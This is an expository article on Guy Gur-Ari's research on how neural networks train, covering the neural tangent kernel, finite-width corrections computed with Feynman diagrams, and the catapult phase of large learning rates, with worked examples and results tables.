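# Guy Gur-Ari's physics-style research on how neural networks train

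## What the program set out to do, and the theory of wide networks it began from

Guy Gur-Ari is a theoretical physicist who moved from string theory to machine learning. Between 2018 and 2020 he led a small research team at Google that used methods from theoretical physics to study how neural networks train. A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, and training sets those parameters from examples. The rules of training fit on one line, but their consequences in a large network are hard to work out. The team's main results were an expansion that corrects the theory of infinitely wide networks for finite width, a phase diagram for the learning rate, and two empirical regularities of training.

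Gur-Ari explained his move from string theory to machine learning in an April 2025 podcast episode, Modern CTO's *Revolutionizing AI as a Physicist with Guy Gur-Ari, Co-Founder at Augment*, which his company sponsored. He had earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute, according to a speaker biography, WeAreDevelopers' *Guy Gur-Ari*, and then took a postdoctoral position at Stanford, where he lost his enthusiasm for string theory. He guessed that the theory was hundreds of years ahead of experiment, because the energies needed to test it are far out of reach. Machine learning was closer to the reverse, with experiment ahead of theory. When he learned about neural networks in high school, he could not see how they would tell a cat from a dog. By his Stanford years they did this routinely, and he took his failed prediction as a sign that something big was happening.

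He and a few colleagues from physics then pitched Google a team devoted to "opening the black box of machine learning models". It began with three people, grew to about ten, and ran two or three projects at a time. For roughly its first two years it worked on training dynamics and vision models, until the language model GPT-3 led it to change focus. This account is a founder's recollection from years later, but the publication record fits it. The dblp bibliography page *Guy Gur-Ari* lists seven papers from December 2018 to October 2020, all on training or the effect of width, and papers on language models from 2021 onward. By 2022 the group was called Blueshift, which *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives as Gur-Ari's affiliation.

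### Loss, learning rate and width

Write θ for the list of all parameters and f(x) for the network's output on an input x. Each training example pairs an input x with a target y. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the targets. Most of the theory uses the squared loss, summed over the training examples:

L = ½ Σ (f(x) − y)²

The gradient ∇L collects the derivatives of L with respect to every parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

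θ → θ − η∇L

The factor η is the learning rate. In practice, engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

A small learning rate η makes training slow, and a large one makes it overshoot. The largest η that works depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. If the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. The steps converge when η is below 2/h. When η is above 2/h, each step lands on the opposite side of the bottom and farther from it.

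Training also needs a starting point, and the usual choice is random numbers. Two runs from different random draws end in different networks, so a theory has to speak about averages over initializations, or about properties that nearly every draw shares. This is where width comes in. A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, one that lies between input and output. With a single hidden layer the network is

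f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(uᵢ·x)

where the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, so the factor in front keeps the output at an ordinary size however wide the network is. At large n the central limit theorem applies, and the outputs of the untrained network follow a Gaussian distribution.

### The neural tangent kernel

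That much concerns a network before it has learned anything. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the simplification survives training. Take steps so small that the parameters move continuously, dθ/dt = −∇L, an idealization with the name gradient flow. By the chain rule the output at x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the squared loss is itself a sum, over the training examples x′, of the error f(x′) − y′ times ∇f(x′). Substituting one into the other gives

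df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The quantity Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to all parameters. It measures how strongly an error at x′ moves the output at x. If the two gradients are perpendicular, correcting the output at one input doesn't change the output at the other.

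The equation holds at any width, but in general it does not help much, because the kernel Θ depends on the parameters and changes as they are trained. The equation for that change contains second derivatives of f, which also change and need their own equation, and so on without end. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit the first equation is enough, because the kernel has the same value for every random initialization and keeps it throughout training.

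The network with one hidden layer shows why. Its kernel is an average over neurons:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [σ(uᵢ·x) σ(uᵢ·x′) + vᵢ² σ′(uᵢ·x) σ′(uᵢ·x′) x·x′]

An average of many independent terms settles at its expected value, which removes the randomness. Because of the 1/√n in front of the network, each weight has a gradient of order 1/√n and moves by only about that much during training, so the terms in the average barely change. The output still changes, because each of the n neurons shifts it by about 1/n and the shifts add up instead of cancelling. One factor of 1/√n in each shift comes from the movement of the weight and the other from the prefactor. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) work through essentially this estimate in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* before treating deeper networks.

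With Θ fixed at its initial value Θ₀, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an exact solution. Let f(t), f₀ and y be the lists of current outputs, initial outputs and targets on the training set, and let Θ₀ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Then

f(t) = y + exp(−tΘ₀)(f₀ − y)

Suppose a network has one training example, with a kernel value of 2, and its untrained output is 1 above the target. The error at time t is exp(−2t), which is 0.37 at t = ½, 0.14 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2. Ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 at each step. After ten steps the error is 0.11, close to the continuous-time value of 0.14 at t = 1. At η = 0.9 the factor is −0.8, so the output alternates between the two sides of the target as it approaches it. Above η = 1 the error grows without limit.

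With many examples, the error decays separately along each eigenvector of Θ₀, a particular pattern of errors across the training set, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, which is nearly the same for every digit, therefore fades about 42 times as fast as the second. In the linear theory, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK on the training set. With a frozen kernel and squared loss, λ is also the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it can serve as a measure of curvature.

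Real networks have finite width, so how much the kernel changes during training has to be measured. Jacot and colleagues compared four-layer networks of widths 500 and 10,000, using ten initializations of each. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly inflated in the narrower networks but barely changed in the wider ones. In a related experiment, the narrower networks also appeared to learn faster. Inflation may explain this, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

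### Lazy training and what it leaves out

There is an equivalent way to state the result in terms of the parameters. If the gradients ∇f never change, the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network stays close to this linear model throughout training if the learning rate is below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues (nearly 2/λ when the smallest eigenvalue is tiny). In their experiments, the linear model closely tracked a residual network, a standard design for images, with 1,024 channels per layer and all 50,000 training images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic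 neural networks" may train this way.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and were much less enthusiastic about it. They attributed it to the scale of the model's output, and argued that width matters only because it changes that scale. If the output of almost any model is multiplied by a large constant and starts near zero, a tiny movement of the parameters will fit the data before the gradients have had time to change. But if the 1/√n in front of the one-layer network is replaced by 1/n, the neurons keep moving even at infinite width.

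A lazy network does not learn features. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from the input and bases its prediction on, such as the presence of an edge in an image. In the linear model, the features are the components of ∇f₀(x), which the random initialization fixes before training. Training determines only how to weight them. The prediction for a new image is its initial value plus a combination of the errors on the training images, and the kernel that determines this combination contains nothing learned from the task. The equations can be solved because the kernel stays fixed during training, but a fixed kernel also rules out learned features.

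Chizat and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance, using widened versions of two image networks on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test accuracy, standard training | Test accuracy, linearized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |

Missing features don't account for the whole gap. The linearized networks reached only 55.0% and 61.0% accuracy on their own training images, so they had failed to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to badly spread eigenvalues. They also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. Linear methods reached 84.2% with random features and 82.3% with hand-designed ones, and ordinary training did better than all of these.

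The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues used learning rates small enough for the continuous-time picture to hold, and found that the match improves with width and worsens as the dataset grows. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks are lazy, but claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. On this evidence, the infinite-width solution correctly describes a regime that good networks mostly leave, so it needs something added before it can describe them.

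### From a solved limit to a prediction

Physicists often start with a simplified problem they can solve exactly and then add corrections. To find the orbit of Mars, they first solve the problem of a single planet and the Sun, then add the pull of Jupiter as a small correction and compare the predicted position with observations. Lee and colleagues defended the study of infinite width on similar grounds, as an extreme limit from which to build toward finite networks and large learning rates. Gur-Ari and his collaborators pursued both extensions. They solved a limit or a deliberately simple model, computed how a less idealized network should differ from it, and trained real networks to test this prediction. String theory could not offer such a test, but it is easy here because anyone with a computer can train networks of different widths and plot the results.

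The theorem of Lee and colleagues bounds the kernel's drift during training at order 1/√n, but the drift they measured fell off more nearly as 1/n. In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) derived the faster rate and the leading correction to the network's outputs. Their derivation relies on a conjecture that they proved for some kinds of network and tested numerically in others, so it is less rigorous than the theorems they built on. Such corrections assume that the network stays near the lazy solution. That assumption fails at learning rates above the threshold, in the catapult phase, so Gur-Ari and his colleagues needed a simple model of a different kind for that case.

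## Corrections for finite width, computed with Feynman diagrams

At finite width, the NTK differs from one random initialization to the next and changes during training. Dyer and Gur-Ari calculated these effects using Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use to organize long calculations with Gaussian averages. Much of the method carries over because the weights of an untrained network are also Gaussian variables.

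### Counting powers of n

The basic object is the correlation function, an average over random initializations of a product of network outputs and their parameter derivatives. Write ∂_μ f for the derivative of the output with respect to the parameter θ_μ. Derivatives must come in pairs that share an index, with a sum over all parameters for each shared index. Two examples are

E[f(x₁) f(x₂)] and E[Σ_μ ∂_μ f(x₁) ∂_μ f(x₂)]

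The first is the covariance of the untrained network's outputs at two inputs, and the second is the average NTK.

Isserlis' theorem reduces such averages to simple ones. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing the variables, and each pairing contributes the product of its pair averages:

E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = E[z₁z₂]E[z₃z₄] + E[z₁z₃]E[z₂z₄] + E[z₁z₄]E[z₂z₃]

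For independent weights of variance one, a pair average is 1 if both members are the same weight and 0 otherwise.

A network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single input set to 1 has the output f = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ. The average of f⁴ contains four sums over neurons, a prefactor of 1/n², four v's and four u's. The v's can be paired in three ways, and so can the u's, which makes nine terms. In three of these terms, the v's and u's pair up in the same way. This leaves two neuron indices free, so each term contributes n²/n² = 1. In the other six, the pairings force all four indices to be equal, so each term contributes n/n² = 1/n. The total is 3 + 6/n.

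A diagram gives the same powers of n without the algebra. It has a dot for each factor of f and a line between two dots for each pair of weights, with one type of line for v and another for u. Every dot has one line of each type, so the lines form closed loops. Each loop leaves one free index and contributes a factor of n, while each dot contributes 1/√n. Four dots therefore give n² × n⁻² = 1 if they form two loops, and 1/n if they form one. Connected diagrams are thus smaller at large width than diagrams that split into separate pieces.

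Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, worked through the same average for a network that squares its hidden values, f = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ². Each of the three pairings of the v's leaves a double sum over neurons i and k of E[uᵢ⁴uₖ⁴]. If the neurons differ, the average is 3 × 3 = 9. If they coincide, it is E[u⁸] = 105. There are n² − n terms of the first kind and n of the second, so

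E[f⁴] = 3(9 + 96/n)

At infinite width this is 27, the fourth moment of a Gaussian variable with the same variance as the network's output, which is 3. At n = 100 it is 29.88, and the excess of 2.88 measures how far the outputs at that width are from Gaussian.

### The bound for a general correlation function

The diagrams can also handle derivatives. Multiplying the derivatives of vᵢ and vⱼ with respect to the same weight vₖ and summing over k gives 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, which equals the pair average E[vᵢvⱼ]. A shared derivative index therefore acts like a line that the diagram must contain. Dyer and Gur-Ari knew of no physics calculation that used derivatives in this way.

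The forced lines group the factors into clusters. Two factors belong to the same cluster if they share a derivative index, directly or through a chain of other factors. Let m be the number of factors, n_e the number of clusters with an even number of members, and n_o the number with an odd number. The conjecture of Dyer and Gur-Ari is that the correlation function is at most of order n^s, with

s = n_e + n_o/2 − m/2

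The linear network with one hidden layer shows where the formula comes from. Lines of the two types alternate around each loop, so every loop has an even number of dots. An even cluster can form a loop of its own, but an odd cluster has to share a loop with another odd cluster. The diagram therefore has at most n_e + n_o/2 loops. Each loop contributes a factor of n, and the m dots together contribute n^(−m/2).

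In deeper networks, each weight matrix has two neuron indices, which complicates the count. Dyer and Gur-Ari used a technique that the physicist Gerard 't Hooft introduced in 1974 for the strong nuclear force. It draws the lines for these matrices double and treats the diagram as a surface divided into faces. A topological inequality limits the number of faces, so a connected diagram with v dots contributes at most n^(1 − v/2) at any depth, and the formula for s does not change.

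For the NTK, the two first derivatives form one even cluster. With n_e = 1, n_o = 0 and m = 2, the exponent is s = 0, so the kernel keeps an ordinary size at large width. Its time derivative contains terms of the form

Σ_μν ∂_μ∂_ν f(x₁) ∂_μ f(x₂) ∂_ν f(x′) f(x′)

Here the first three factors form one cluster and the last factor forms another, so n_e = 0, n_o = 2 and m = 4, which gives the exponent s = −1. The terms with the target y′ in place of the last f(x′) average to zero because they change sign when all the output weights do. The kernel's average initial rate of change is therefore of order 1/n.

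Dyer and Gur-Ari showed that taking further time derivatives of the kernel never raises the exponent, so every derivative, not just the first, is of order 1/n at the start of training. If the kernel can be expanded as a Taylor series in time, and if that expansion can be interchanged with the large-width limit, then the kernel's average drift from its starting value after any fixed training time is also of order 1/n. The earlier bound was n^(−1/2). Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 therefore shrinks the drift by a factor of 100, while the earlier bound guaranteed only a factor of 10. The variance of the drift is of order 1/n², so the 1/n scaling holds for typical networks as well as for the average.

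### Equations for the first correction

The conjecture gives powers of n but no coefficients. To find the actual size of the correction, Dyer and Gur-Ari returned to the endless chain of equations that the infinite-width limit cuts short. Define O₁ = f, and obtain each later function from the one before:

O_s(x₁, …, x_s) = Σ_μ ∂_μ O_{s−1}(x₁, …, x_{s−1}) ∂_μ f(x_s)

The second function, O₂, is the NTK. Under gradient flow with squared loss, each function changes at a rate that the next one determines:

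dO_s/dt = −Σ O_{s+1}(x₁, …, x_s, x′) (f(x′) − y′)

where the sum runs over the training examples. Because all s factors of O_s belong to a single cluster, the functions shrink in steps. O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n, and O₅ and O₆ are of order 1/n². To calculate the outputs up to order 1/n, one can therefore set O₅ and everything after it to zero. O₄ then stays constant, and the remaining equations can be solved one after another.

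Let Δ(x, t) be the error on training example x in the infinite-width solution. With O₃ and O₄ at their initial values, and with the two inputs of the kernel left out of the notation, the change in the kernel is

Θ₁(t) = −∫₀ᵗ dt′ Σ O₃(x) Δ(x, t′) + ∫₀ᵗ dt′ ∫₀ᵗ′ dt″ Σ O₄(x, x′) Δ(x′, t″) Δ(x, t′)

Putting Θ₀ + Θ₁ into the equation for the outputs gives the correction to the outputs. Here Θ₀ is the actual finite network's kernel at initialization, which a computer can evaluate directly.

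We can check this by hand for the linear network above. With one training example at input 1, the chain is O₃ = 4f/n, O₄ = 4Θ/n and O₅ = 16f/n². Suppose the kernel starts at 2, the output starts at 0, and the target is 3. The first-order formula gives a final kernel of 2 + 9/n, while the exact equations give √(4 + 36/n). These are 2.090 and 2.088 at n = 100, and 2.90 and 2.76 at n = 10, so the first correction is very accurate at width 100 but noticeably off at width 10.

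Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau independently derived largely the same chain of equations, which they called the Neural Tangent Hierarchy. Dyer and Gur-Ari were finishing their own paper when Huang and Yau's appeared, and they acknowledge the overlap.

### Tests and proofs

Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the exponents on networks with three hidden layers, at seven widths doubling from 128 to 8,192, with 1,000 random initializations at each width. They fitted a power of n to each correlation function for three choices of σ: linear, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and tanh (a smooth S-shaped function).

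| Correlation function | Bound s | Linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outputs | 0 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| NTK | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Term in the NTK's first time derivative | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| Third derivative with three first derivatives | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |
| Two clusters of three factors | −2 | −2.05 | −2.01 | −1.99 |

Every row is consistent with the conjecture, which sets only an upper limit. In the fourth row, however, the values for linear and ReLU networks shrink faster than the limit requires, by a full power of n. Aitken and Gur-Ari repeated the measurement with six activation functions. The three smooth, curved functions gave exponents near −1, and the three made of straight pieces gave exponents near −2. A full diagram count for linear networks also gives −2. Curved functions add terms that are absent in the linear case and can be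 larger.

Dyer and Gur-Ari also trained networks to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit. After 1,024 steps, the average change in the kernel scaled as 1/n, and the first-order formulas closely matched the kernel and output of individual networks.

The proofs cover less than the experiments. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for linear networks of any depth, for ReLU networks when all the inputs in the correlation function are the same, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth σ. Aitken and Gur-Ari then proved it for networks of any depth with polynomial σ. A polynomial can approximate tanh as closely as one likes, but the theorem does not cover tanh itself. The conjecture remained unproved in these papers for deep tanh networks and for deep ReLU networks with different inputs.

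In *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Andreassen and Dyer extended the conjecture to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. They proved it for linear convolutional networks and those with one hidden layer. Here n is the number of channels, or filters per layer. At initialization, the fitted powers for the kernel's rate of change were between 0.96 and 1.08, compared with a predicted 1. After training to perfect accuracy on 20 images, the fitted powers for the kernel's drift ranged from 0.84 to 1.15 across the architectures the conjecture covers. The agreement is looser after training partly because higher-order terms still matter at moderate widths.

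### Networks against their kernels

The expansion corrects an infinitely wide network that learns no features, so its usefulness depends on how close good networks are to that one. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). They trained the finite networks with a small learning rate and no regularization to match the theory's conditions.

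| Architecture | Finite network | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82% | 58.05% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 56.68% | 66.64% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.26% | 76.97% |

Pooling here means averaging over all positions of the image before the final layer. The kernel is more accurate than the finite network in two of the three cases. Much of the fully connected network's deficit comes from noise in its random initialization, which the kernel prediction averages out. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 such networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, level with the kernel. Averaging raised the pooled network's accuracy to about 84%, so noise can't explain its lead over the kernel, which widened.

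Ordinary training practices also change the ranking. With a different but equivalent scaling of the weights, the convolutional network without pooling reached 60.73%. With a penalty on large weights and early stopping, it reached 75.85%, above its kernel's 66.78%. Such practices take the network away from the lazy solution, so the expansion is least accurate for the best image networks in this comparison.

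Andreassen and Dyer asked what the expansion implies for the test loss, the loss on examples that the network has not trained on. If the outputs are f⁽⁰⁾ + f⁽¹⁾/n plus smaller terms, then

L_test = L_test(f⁽⁰⁾) + (1/n) Σ (f⁽⁰⁾(x) − y) f⁽¹⁾(x) + …

The gap between the finite network and its linearized version must shrink as 1/n, but it can have either sign. Both signs appeared in one experiment, in which a four-layer convolutional network learned to tell airplanes from automobiles. The finite network had the lower test loss after 280 steps and the higher one after 10,000, and the gap shrank as 1/n at both times. Whether finite width helps or hurts can therefore depend on when training stops.

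### From width to scaling laws

The 1/n gap became part of a theory of scaling laws, which describe how test loss falls as a power of model size or dataset size. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer and colleagues argued that if the loss has a smooth expansion around infinite width, its distance from the infinite-width value must fall as 1/n, whatever the task. They called this variance-limited scaling, and it applies to networks that are already large for their dataset. They distinguished it from resolution-limited scaling, in which the power is usually smaller and depends on the data. The expansion in width explains the variance-limited exponent, but not the slower improvement developers see when they enlarge models and datasets in the resolution-limited regime.

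Widening a network normally also adds parameters, so such measurements do not show which of the two helps. In *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) widened a network while fixing a random selection of its weights at zero to keep the number of trainable weights constant. They used ResNet-18, a residual network, on the large ImageNet benchmark. At width 64, with 11.7 million weights, its accuracy was 68.03%. At width 181, the ordinary network had 90.7 million weights and reached 70.91%, while the sparse network reached 70.66% with only the original 11.7 million. Width alone therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain. At width 256, the sparse network's accuracy fell slightly to 70.53%, and its training accuracy also declined.

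Golubeva and colleagues suggested that a wider sparse network does better because its kernel at initialization is closer to the infinite-width kernel. They calculated this distance for a network with one hidden layer, using only the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights. On handwritten digits, the distance was smallest at about the width where the trained network did best. This is a correlation in a small model, and the pooled network did better than its own kernel, which is a reason for caution. Still, starting close to the infinite-width kernel may help a network even if it then moves away and learns features.

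### Other starting points

The first correction includes a little feature learning, since Θ₁ depends on the training targets. But this falls as 1/n, so wider networks learn features less. Greg Yang and Edward Hu avoided this in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) by changing how the initial weights and the learning rate scale with width. With suitable choices, the features still change by a finite amount as n goes to infinity, but the resulting limit no longer has the simple exponential solution of the lazy limit.

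Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin kept the expansion in 1/n and developed it into a book-length effective theory, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). In their account, the ratio of depth to width controls the size of the corrections, so a deep network can be far from the lazy limit at a width that would bring a shallow one close to it.

Diagrams also work outside the lazy regime. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) expand the loss in powers of training time and use diagrams to calculate each coefficient. The coefficients are polynomials in the size of the problem, the size of the model and the variance of the initial weights. Different terms dominate depending on how these three quantities grow together, and each case corresponds to a different learning regime, including the NTK regime and others that allow features to change.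 In several cases they sum the whole series to get an explicit formula for the loss, whereas Dyer and Gur-Ari stopped at the first correction. Their main model approximates a large array of numbers by a sum of simple products, so it still differs considerably from a practical neural network.

Researchers also still use the infinite-width limit to study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Gur-Ari returned to it in 2024 with Itay Lavie and Zohar Ringel in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the same limit, in which the scores that determine how strongly a transformer connects two input positions follow a Gaussian distribution at initialization.

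## A phase diagram for the learning rate

The expansion in 1/n holds only for learning rates below 2/λ₀. Real networks often train successfully at higher rates, where the linear theory predicts divergence. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, including Dyer and Gur-Ari, gave an explanation in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). They solved a very small model, then checked how much of its behavior appears in ordinary image networks.

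### A model with one training example

The model is the linear network from the previous section, f = n^(−1/2) v·u, with a single input of 1 and a target of 0. Its loss is f²/2, and its kernel is a single number:

λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n

A step of gradient descent changes u by −ηfv/√n and v by −ηfu/√n. Multiplying out the new dot product and the new squared lengths gives

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

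with the old values of f and λ on the right-hand sides. These equations are exact, and no endless chain of further equations follows them. The loss is zero wherever u and v are perpendicular, whatever their lengths, so the model has flat minima with short weight vectors and sharp minima with long ones. A linearized network with squared loss has no such variety, because all its minima have the same curvature.

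At the start, f and λ have ordinary sizes and the terms with 1/n are tiny, so each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ₀. What happens next depends on the learning rate:

- **Lazy phase, η below 2/λ₀.** The multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The output shrinks to zero before λ has changed by more than about 1/n.
- **Catapult phase, η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀.** The multiplier is below −1, so f changes sign at each step and grows. Since ηλ is below 4, every change in λ is negative. These changes become large once f² is comparable to n, and after λ has dropped below 2/η the output converges.
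- **Divergent phase, η above 4/λ₀.** The changes in λ are now positive, so f and λ drive each other upward.

Here is a run in the catapult phase, with n = 100, λ₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and f₀ = 1:

| Step | f | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.985 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.925 | 6.98 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.692 | 17.28 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.934 | 9.99 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.155 | 0.02 |

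The curvature λ first falls below 2/η = 1.33 at step 4. The output f begins to shrink slightly earlier, between steps 3 and 4, because the term η²f²/n has reached 0.78 and cancels half of 1 − ηλ = −1.54. That term can't produce convergence alone, because it fades as f shrinks, and growth would resume if λ were still above 2/η. After step 5, f shrinks by about a quarter at each step and λ settles near 0.15. With η = 0.8, in the lazy phase, the same starting point leads to a final λ of about 1.97.

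The excursion is short because the growth is exponential. In this example |f| roughly doubles at each early step and must reach about √n, which takes about 3 steps at n = 100, 7 at n = 10,000 and 10 at n = 1,000,000. The number of steps grows like log(n). The usual infinite-width limit keeps the number of steps fixed, so training never reaches the point where the curvature falls. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow with log(n) instead, and the catapult phase then still occurs at infinite width.

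This also explains why the expansion in 1/n fails here. While f is growing, the first correction to it is of order f³/n, the next of order f⁵/n², and so on. When |f| reaches √n, all these terms are of order √n, so any truncation discards terms as large as those it keeps. Physicists call such behavior non-perturbative. In the modified limit, the final curvature is constant as a function of η up to 2/λ₀ and then changes abruptly, which is characteristic of a phase transition. Near the transition, the number of steps to convergence should grow as 1/|ηλ₀ − 2|. Lewkowycz and colleagues confirmed this in the one-example model at width 16,000.

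### Tests on image networks

The derivation is not guaranteed to hold for deep nonlinear networks, so Lewkowycz and colleagues treated 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀ as predictions. For a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the predicted threshold was 6.25. For Wide ResNet 28-10, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.18. In both cases, λ stayed constant early in training at learning rates below the threshold. Above it, the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps, and λ ended up below 2/η.

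The model's upper limit of 4/λ₀ did not carry over to ReLU networks, which kept training up to about 12/λ₀, while a tanh network stopped closer to 4/λ₀. The 12 is an empirical fit with no derivation. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspected that ReLU provides a second way of lowering the curvature. In *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, Meltzer and Liu (2023) later saw ReLU networks activate fewer neurons as the learning rate rose past the threshold. They also proved that the catapult phase exists in a much larger class of models, by showing that the weights shrink whenever the loss becomes large.

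The model also predicts that lazy training resumes once the excursion ends. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearized a small network after ten steps, and the linear version matched the full network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. In this case, the catapult moved the network to a flatter region, where the linear theory worked again.

They then conjectured that networks generalize best in the catapult phase. With a fixed number of training steps, both a convolutional network and the Wide ResNet did best on CIFAR-10 at learning rates above 2/λ₀ and close to the maximum. But this comparison favors large learning rates, because a network with a tiny one has barely changed by the end of training. A fairer test keeps η × steps the same across runs, then lowers the learning rate to the same final value in each to equalize the noise from random batches. In that test, the Wide ResNet still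 did best above 2/λ₀, while the convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum learning rate and did not track curvature.

These comparisons generally used one random initialization per setting. All the experiments used squared loss, and nearly all used plain stochastic gradient descent. With momentum, a common variant in which each step includes part of the previous one, the curvature of ReLU networks changed even at learning rates expected to fall in the lazy phase.

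### How the boundaries shifted

Later work mostly measures the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, which is close to λ at large width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, mapped the phases by depth and width, writing the learning rate as c divided by the initial sharpness. With squared loss, the sharpness began to drop steeply near c = 2 across their networks, as predicted.

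The temporary rise in the loss is less universal. In a convolutional network with 5 layers and 512 channels, the loss first rose at c = 2.82 and training diverged above 17.14. With 10 layers and 128 channels, the figures were 36.75 and 48.50. Deep, narrow networks thus have a wide range of learning rates in which the sharpness falls steeply while the loss falls too. This range disappeared when Kalra and Barkeshli set the network's initial output to zero. They also tested whether catapults throw a network from one valley into another. For moderate catapults, the loss on the straight line between the parameters before and after the catapult never exceeded its initial value, so both points lay in the same valley.

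The ratio of the maximum learning rate to 1/λ₀ varies, as the values 17.14 and 48.50 already suggest. In *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2022) searched for the largest learning rate at which a fully connected network could at least match a linear classifier within ten passes through the data. In sufficiently wide networks, this rate fell roughly as (depth × width)^(−0.7). It was always above 2 divided by the initial sharpness, but the ratio between them changed with network size.

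With several training examples, the kernel has several eigenvalues, each with its own learning-rate threshold. In an example from *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022), the thresholds were 0.37 and 0.39. At learning rates between them, only the largest eigenvalue fell, and above 0.39 the second largest fell too.

Classification usually uses logistic or cross-entropy loss, whose curvature depends on the network's output. In *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that a linear network with one hidden layer has a catapult phase under logistic loss when two identical inputs have opposite labels. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the three phases no longer apply, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, without reaching a minimum. In Kalra and Barkeshli's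 experiments with cross-entropy, the sharpness began to drop at c between 2 and 4.

### The edge of stability

Lewkowycz and colleagues limited their claim of constant curvature in the lazy phase to the early part of training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked networks through to the end of training, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods.

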